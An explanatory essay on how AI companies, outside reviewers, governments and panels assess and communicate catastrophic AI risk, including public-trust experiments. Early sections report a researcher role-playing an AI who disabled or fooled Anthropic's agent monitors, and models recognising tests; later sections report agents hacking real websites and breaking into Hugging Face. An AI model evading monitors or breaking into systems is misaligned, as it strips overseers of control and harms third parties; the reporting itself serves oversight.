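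Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher played the role of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

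METR disclosed that it let any company withdraw without the public finding out, and that it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. Letting companies withdraw quietly could distort the public record, because a company with bad results has the most reason to withdraw. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

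### The difference between 0.01% and 1%

Anthropic and METR both give their main verdicts in words. A company could describe a risk of either 0.01% or 1% as "very low but not negligible" without lying, but the difference can decide what a government should do. The regulator who could prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe by delaying a model, at a cost of $1 billion, should do so if the risk is 1% but not if it is 0.01%. In the invented example above, one wrong claim raised the risk from 0.025% to 1.25%, and the published verdict might not have changed.

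METR's verdict on the four companies has the same weakness. METR used the word "plausibly" to mean that it would not rule out a small rogue deployment, but one reader may take the word to mean a 5% chance and another a 60% chance.

The usual argument for describing risk in words rather than numbers is that a figure such as 0.3% would look far more precise than the evidence behind it. METR's conclusions about means and opportunity are also easier to check than a probability would be, because someone can test whether a monitor catches a particular kind of behaviour.

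A company could still publish an upper bound. If Anthropic would not call a 5% risk "very low", it could say it believes the risk is below 5%, or below whatever figure it has in mind. It would be claiming much less than if it gave an exact probability, and reviewers would have something definite to dispute. Similarly, METR suggested that Anthropic's next staff survey include an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage.

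### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's next major risk report was 186 pages long and covered events up to 15 July 2026. It also covered a model for internal use only, which Anthropic described as "somewhat more capable" than its Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), went through the report's argument claim by claim.

Anthropic divided the risk from misaligned models, meaning those that act in ways their developers would reject, into three parts. One was misbehaviour it already knew about. The others were severe misbehaviour it had not detected, either across many situations or only in particular ones. For each part, the risk is:

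chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic also claims that the models have little ability to act covertly, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests that a model might recognise as tests.

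Anthropic also argued that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from severe misbehaviour that was widespread but undetected. Mowshowitz disagrees and says that if the company has failed to notice a problem, it probably hasn't prevented the damage either. Anthropic at first missed a problem in one evaluation, where models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. It discovered this only during a large review of old records, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

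On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's claims added up to a "very low" risk, but the company called the risk "low" to allow for its own uncertainty. This is a verbal version of Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that an argument is wrong. The adjustment is in the right direction, but readers can't tell how large it is because neither label has a number.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least do so next time. He still found the report moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst, because the company had disclosed several embarrassing facts that it could have withheld. For example, some of its AI agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

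### OpenAI's safety cases and embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for companies to make the safety argument earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

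In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for models at three stages. OpenAI confines models to isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

OpenAI has traditionally decided internally which safeguards a model needs before release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An internal review can stop a bad release, but the public has to trust the company that the review was serious.

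On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of partners, but said that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

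Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected internal evaluations and safety case documents. They can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce controls its own report, though OpenAI can request redactions. It can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the full findings will go to the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

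Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research may explain publicly what limited its work.

### How independent the reviewers were

The table compares three of these arrangements in the five respects that matter for a reviewer's independence.

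| | Reviews of Anthropic, 2026 | Four-company assessment | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic invited METR | Each company chose to take part and could leave quietly | OpenAI approves each member of the team |
| Pay | AI companies give METR free use of models | AI companies give METR free use of models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Stake in the result | Needs good relations with companies | Needs good relations with companies | Plans a larger project with OpenAI in 2027 |
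| Access | Confidential documents and written answers | Best internal models and confidential information | Selected models, evaluations and documents |
| Right to publish | Anthropic could veto the review | Companies could withhold their own secrets but not block the report | Editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |

The reviewers do worst on appointment, because every arrangement depends on the company's consent. METR's criticism in May shows that a reviewer can still publicly reject a company's argument, and Anthropic didn't use its veto. But outsiders wouldn't know about a vetoed review unless the reviewer had already announced it. Anthropic let METR announce that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easier to notice.

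Outside reviewers now have a stronger right to publish. Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews in March and May, but none of the four companies could block METR's joint report. Transluce's access to a stronger, unreleased model is valuable to OpenAI's board, but it won't help the public judge that model.

Voluntary review also misses the companies that most need it. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded Anthropic highest overall. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not take part in METR's four-company assessment.

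### Secrecy, expertise and the critics' reply

The companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of how they train models would help competitors, and details of security or dangerous abilities could help attackers. METR checked Anthropic's redactions in 2025 and found them reasonable, and it largely agreed with the March 2026 redactions.

Companies also have reason to rely on their own experts, who built the models and use them every day. Anthropic's staff resolved several of METR's objections by explaining things that outsiders could not have known. METR also admitted that it lacked the expertise in biological weapons or cybersecurity to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research was a good early indicator for other dangerous fields.

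But outsiders caught mistakes that insiders had made, including the wrong answer about training pressure and the missing response in the survey. Confidentiality also justifies redacting a passage but not vetoing a whole review. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

Apollo Research argues that outsiders need more access. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo points out that a model can do damage inside a company long before then, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind a recent hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles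 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one by one and publish the results. Apollo would gain from the extra work.

### What employees could add

Published risk assessments can lag behind the models a company's staff are using. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's four-company assessment covered February and March. Employees may therefore have newer evidence than any outside reader.

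An employee who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% might also accept the word "low" in a company report but think the model far too dangerous to release. An outside body could find out how many employees, if any, hold that view by surveying them in confidence, including those who work on the models every day. It could ask each for the chance of a catastrophe as a percentage and publish the full range of answers. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessors already provide for discussions with employees, which would be an obvious place to start.

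## Assessments by governments and international panels

Like AI companies, public bodies have mostly described AI catastrophe in words rather than numbers. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The British government commissioned the report, according to the think tank IISD. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helps run its secretariat.

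### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. An advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on a draft. Senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also comment. The writers decide which comments to accept, and no government has to approve the text. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not listed among the nominating countries for the 2026 edition.

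In that edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving. They report that experts disagree about whether outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible.

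Their section on loss of control gives no probability. They don't say outright why, but their account suggests that the reason is gaps in the evidence. They found too little detailed modelling of the threat, and too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour researchers see in laboratories would grow into loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing this risk as a research topic in its own right, so the methods are evidently still immature.

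The contributors would also find it hard to agree on a single figure. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think governments should not base policy on such figures.

But a panel can publish its members' estimates without agreeing on a single number. The 2026 edition already includes forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio could also ask each of the 100 or so contributors for a probability of loss of control by a given date, and publish all the answers. The answers would have the usual weaknesses of expert surveys, but readers would learn how many people "some experts" refers to.

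### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members come from companies and governments as well as universities, but serve in a personal capacity.

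The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) says in its summary, without giving a likelihood, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in the UN's press release (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is neither an estimate of the risk nor a bound on it, because it would be true whether the chance of such harm were 50% or one in a million.

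The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. But the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers of the summary can't tell whether anyone objected to the sentence about catastrophe.

In September 2026 the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the same three conditions that Bengio and colleagues listed in February, and reports that all three were present in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

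The two panels define "loss of control" differently. In the UN brief, it means that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The February definition is much narrower, and the incident would not meet it because people stopped the agents. Anyone who estimates the chance of loss of control therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

The same warning from both panels does not amount to two independent opinions. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two of the first report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. The UN panel's most recent brief, from November, is about how countries can build AI capacity, not about catastrophe.

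### National assessments

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. It called for separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences, where these were feasible and credible. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It concludes that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

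RAND's chapter on AI covers how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of economies and infrastructure, and then whether it could leave humanity without power over its own future. Separating the two questions is useful because some of the disasters in the first have happened before. An analyst can start from how often pandemics occur and estimate how much AI might change that rate, but no comparable starting point exists for humanity losing power over its future.

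Britain's National Risk Register puts likelihoods on a scale. For each danger, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The 2023 edition uses these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 |

The likelihood scores cover a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards and a two-year period for deliberate attacks. Officials judge how likely an attack is from the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

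In the 2023 edition, the government described AI in words and gave it no score. It classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing challenge rather than a single event. But some AI events would fit the scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's answers implied about a 16% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. A probability of that size would score 4 for likelihood in a national register.

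The scale works less well for the worst cases because its highest impact band and lowest likelihood band are open-ended. A 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths gets the same two scores as a 0.1% chance that everyone in Britain dies. A register that included extinction would need to split both bands.

### Confidence and likelihood at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a more developed system for expressing uncertainty. Under its 2010 guidance, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, authors should rate their confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of an event.

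Authors first judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Together these determine a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence supports a probability, authors can then use a standard term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
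| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidance generally reserves these terms for findings made with high or very high confidence. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and the disagreement without using the terms.

Applied to AI, the system might assign high confidence to the claim that models can sometimes recognise a test, because several research teams have found this. It would assign no likelihood to the claim that such behaviour will lead to a catastrophe, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The lowest likelihood term would be little help, since it covers everything from zero to 1%, and a regulator may need to distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

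A minister could also take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", when it means that the evidence is weak. The event could still be probable.

The IPCC has found one way to report a dangerous possibility on thin evidence. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. The IPCC added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because ice sheet behaviour was so uncertain. Engineers designing a flood barrier can test their plans against 2 metres without knowing its probability. An AI panel could similarly describe a particular event, with a date and a scale of damage, and ask whether a government's plans would cope. The event needs to be specific because a government can't test its plans against a term as vague as "catastrophic outcomes".

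### Whether consensus is too slow and too cautious

The main complaint about consensus panels is that the search for agreement can play down extreme possibilities, which are often the ones that matter most to policy. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made this argument in *The Limits of Consensus*. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s. That range was easier to remember than the report's disclosure that the projection left out a possible acceleration of ice flow, which the IPCC's models could not yet capture.

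Delay in publishing assessments matters more for AI than for climate. The IPCC takes more than five years to complete each round of reports. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February and used evidence published before December 2025. It described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible, but by the summer OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

Defenders can reply that much of the IPCC's delay comes from governments approving its summaries line by line, a step that the *International AI Safety Report* does not require. The UN panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, and it responded to the Hugging Face incident within months. The press release was not especially cautious either, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

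Broad membership also gives a panel's findings political weight. The UN panel has American, Chinese and Russian members, so a government would find it harder to dismiss a warning as the work of one country or camp. But governments have to accept the panel itself as well as its science. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they neglect either scientific independence or political legitimacy.

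Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed that the UN produce broad reports with deep involvement from its member states, while independent scientists write a narrower annual assessment of advanced AI. The two existing panels roughly follow this plan. Neither panel can tell a minister what a model released last week can do, because that requires an organisation that runs its own tests.

### Britain checks OpenAI's rating

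In November 2026 OpenAI rated the cyber capability of its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical". Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI and a security firm had spent five months building the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

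| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI concluded the results supported OpenAI's rating of both newer models. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. They are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on other networks. The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

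The private evaluator Irregular had reached a more mixed result in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test using real software and hardware, and none of the "Elite" ones. Both results can be right, because the tests used different targets and a rating can depend heavily on which targets count as well defended.

Unlike METR and other outside reviewers, AISI is funded by the government and does not need to win contracts from AI companies. But it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off, and the rating it confirmed was already at the top of OpenAI's scale. Its independence will face a better test when its measurements suggest that a company has rated a model too low.

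These tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on who gets access, whether the safeguards hold and how well people defend real networks. AISI's result would be one input to an estimate of that chance, and much firmer evidence than a survey of a company's own staff.

Regular testing also gives a public body a track record. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had already revised another forecast, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Newer models then exceeded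 the revised trend too. AISI underestimated AI's progress each time, which is a reason to suspect that its next forecast will also be too low.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries that disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require developers to use any. About every three months, developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers before a model's public release, though the public won't necessarily see them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with annual revenues above $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer.

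The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from their most capable models for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They can give these estimates in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

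The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company sends its full report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can then question the reasoning behind an estimate. Most outside experts can't do so because the public gets at most a summary.

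None of the three major AI proposals before the US Congress had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

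The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would deal with the greatest weakness of the current reviews, that companies can refuse them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If AISI's February estimate held, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

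## Experiments on how the public responds to uncertain risk estimates

Scientists and officials often leave uncertainty out of public statements because they expect that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with about 5,800 people in total, that tested this expectation by showing some people a figure with its uncertainty and others the same figure without it.

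### What admitting uncertainty costs

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust in the number and in the report's writers from 1 to 7.

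Trust in the number averaged 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 when it gave a range, and 3.51 when it expressed the uncertainty in words. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled their first four experiments. The table gives each effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

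| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range beside a best estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that a randomly chosen reader of the plain figure would trust what they read more than a randomly chosen reader of the verbal statement would about 65% of the time. The same comparison with a reader of the range gives 54%, and no effect would give 50%.

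The third experiment, with 1,200 people, compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. Giving a best estimate of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust, but giving the same range without the best estimate reduced trust in the number. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice that it implied uncertainty. An official who announces "an estimated 1% risk" probably won't make the public aware that the 1% is uncertain.

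The fourth experiment showed migration figures to 1,050 people chosen to match the British population. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but admitting uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. In the fifth, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range had no measurable effect on trust. About three quarters of these readers had a degree, and they already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7. An AI company can't count on its readers viewing it that favorably.

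The experiments suggest that officials can be open about uncertainty without losing much trust, but none of the formats increased trust. The experiments also don't show how people would react to an assessment given only in words, such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", because readers of the verbal statement also saw an exact figure.

### Forecasts and revisions

Someone could in principle count unemployed people or tigers today, but an AI catastrophe lies in the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic on uncertainty about both the present and the future.

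In one experiment, 10,519 people in 12 countries were told that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the source.

In a later experiment, 2,309 people in Britain saw either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. People generally saw the forecast as less certain than the past week's average, but they trusted it and its source just as much, with or without the range.

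Kerr and colleagues also describe a contrary result from another COVID-19 study, in which people who saw a range for future deaths instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists. This may be because the range replaced the best estimate, as it did in the format that reduced trust in the unemployment figure. An AI expert who says only "1% to 20%" is using the same format, which is a practical reason to add a best guess.

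Estimates of AI risk also span a far wider range than the estimates in these experiments. The top of the COVID-19 forecast was about three times the bottom, and the top of the widest unemployment range was about 13 times the bottom. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptical and concerned forecasters started with estimates that differed by a factor of 250. Readers might take a range that wide to mean that nobody knows how large the risk is, and they would be mostly right.

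Revisions may be harder to explain than ranges. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read an estimate of Britain's national output, and some were also warned that it was "likely to be revised". The warning did not affect trust in the source. But the experiment did not test how people react when an estimate falls sharply, as the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth did within a week.

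### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Many official assessments express probabilities in words from a fixed scale, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability its authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the IPCC's definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

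| Phrase | The panel's meaning | Median reading without a range in the sentence | Median reading with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Even when the sentence said that "very unlikely" meant below 10%, the median reading was 17%. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a confusing double negative, but answers did not differ systematically between sentences. Carelessness may explain part of the error, since a random answer will nearly always be too high when the correct one is below 10%.

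This kind of misreading makes the climate panel's warning that more heat waves are "very likely" sound weaker. It would make an AI catastrophe described as "very unlikely" sound more likely than intended, because many readers would take the phrase to mean a one in three chance.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a larger study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, report that 40% of interpretations matched the panel's definitions when the sentence included the numbers, against 27% when readers had a link to a table. Readers opened the link only one time in eight.

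Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each probability phrase covered. On average, participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% when the sentences used words alone and by 66% when they also gave the official range in brackets. Putting the official ranges in a linked table or a pop-up note helped much less.

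Numbers alone may be enough to communicate a probability. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a fictional forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Participants understood the intended probability equally well from numbers alone and from numbers with words, and less well from words alone. Mandel and Irwin also cite a study in which people overestimated the risk of a cancer treatment's side effect when it was given as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the text also called the side effect "common".

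Forecasters tend to prefer to express uncertainty in words, while the people who receive forecasts prefer numbers. One reason is that forecasters worry about false precision. Mandel and Irwin mention another, which is that words make it harder to check whether the forecaster was right.

Budescu recommends printing a numerical range beside every probability phrase and redefining the phrases to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, definitions based on how the public uses the words raised agreement from 26% to around 40%. For AI, redefining the phrases could backfire, because "very unlikely" would cover an even wider range than the present 0 to 10%, which is already too wide to guide a regulator.

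These experiments mostly test whether readers can report the number the writer had in mind, which is easy when the text states it. They don't show that readers understand the number or make better decisions with it. The rarest events they described were "very unlikely", which is far more probable than the risks in many safety claims. None of them tested whether people respond differently to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, those probabilities correspond to 800,000 and 8,000 expected deaths.

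In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was presented. This suggests that they may not have a firm sense of what a published risk of one in a million means.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe worry that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

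The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was much weaker. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the second experiment's looks unlikely.

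In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that readers who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But people using rating scales can report high concern about every risk, while a legislature has limited time and money. The experiments don't show whether years of warnings about extinction change what governments spend or which laws they pass.

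Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners from the Seismic Foundation and other organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They report that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This may be useful advice for a campaign, but an official estimate has a different purpose, and raising concern is good only if people were not concerned enough before.

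### Whom people trust to judge AI risk

People can worry about a risk without trusting anyone in particular to measure it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In 2025, Gallup found that majorities favoured government regulation and testing by independent experts.

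Companies start at a disadvantage because many people distrust them. Euronews reported in August 2026 that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself (*AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*). Gallup (2026) found that most Americans had little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust had declined, though the question covered businesses in general, not just AI developers.

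The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. People may also want a regulator to make decisions even if they don't think it is the best judge of risk.

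People seem to agree less when they have to choose a particular institution. Just Capital, which surveys Americans about business, found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration was the most popular choice, but one in five people were unsure. Overall, 18% chose a coalition of AI industry leaders, compared with 29% of people who use AI every day.

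According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on polls from more than 30 countries, people's trust in their own governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. An estimate from a national government might therefore be widely believed in one country and dismissed in another, even if the evidence were identical.

### Trust that an estimate has not earned

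A format can also raise trust in a bad estimate. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some readers a range half as wide as the real one and others a range twice as wide, and varied the verbal statement in the same way. Readers had no way to tell which version was accurate. They did not see the narrower version as any more certain than the original, but they trusted both the number and its source slightly more, with effect sizes of about 0.25.

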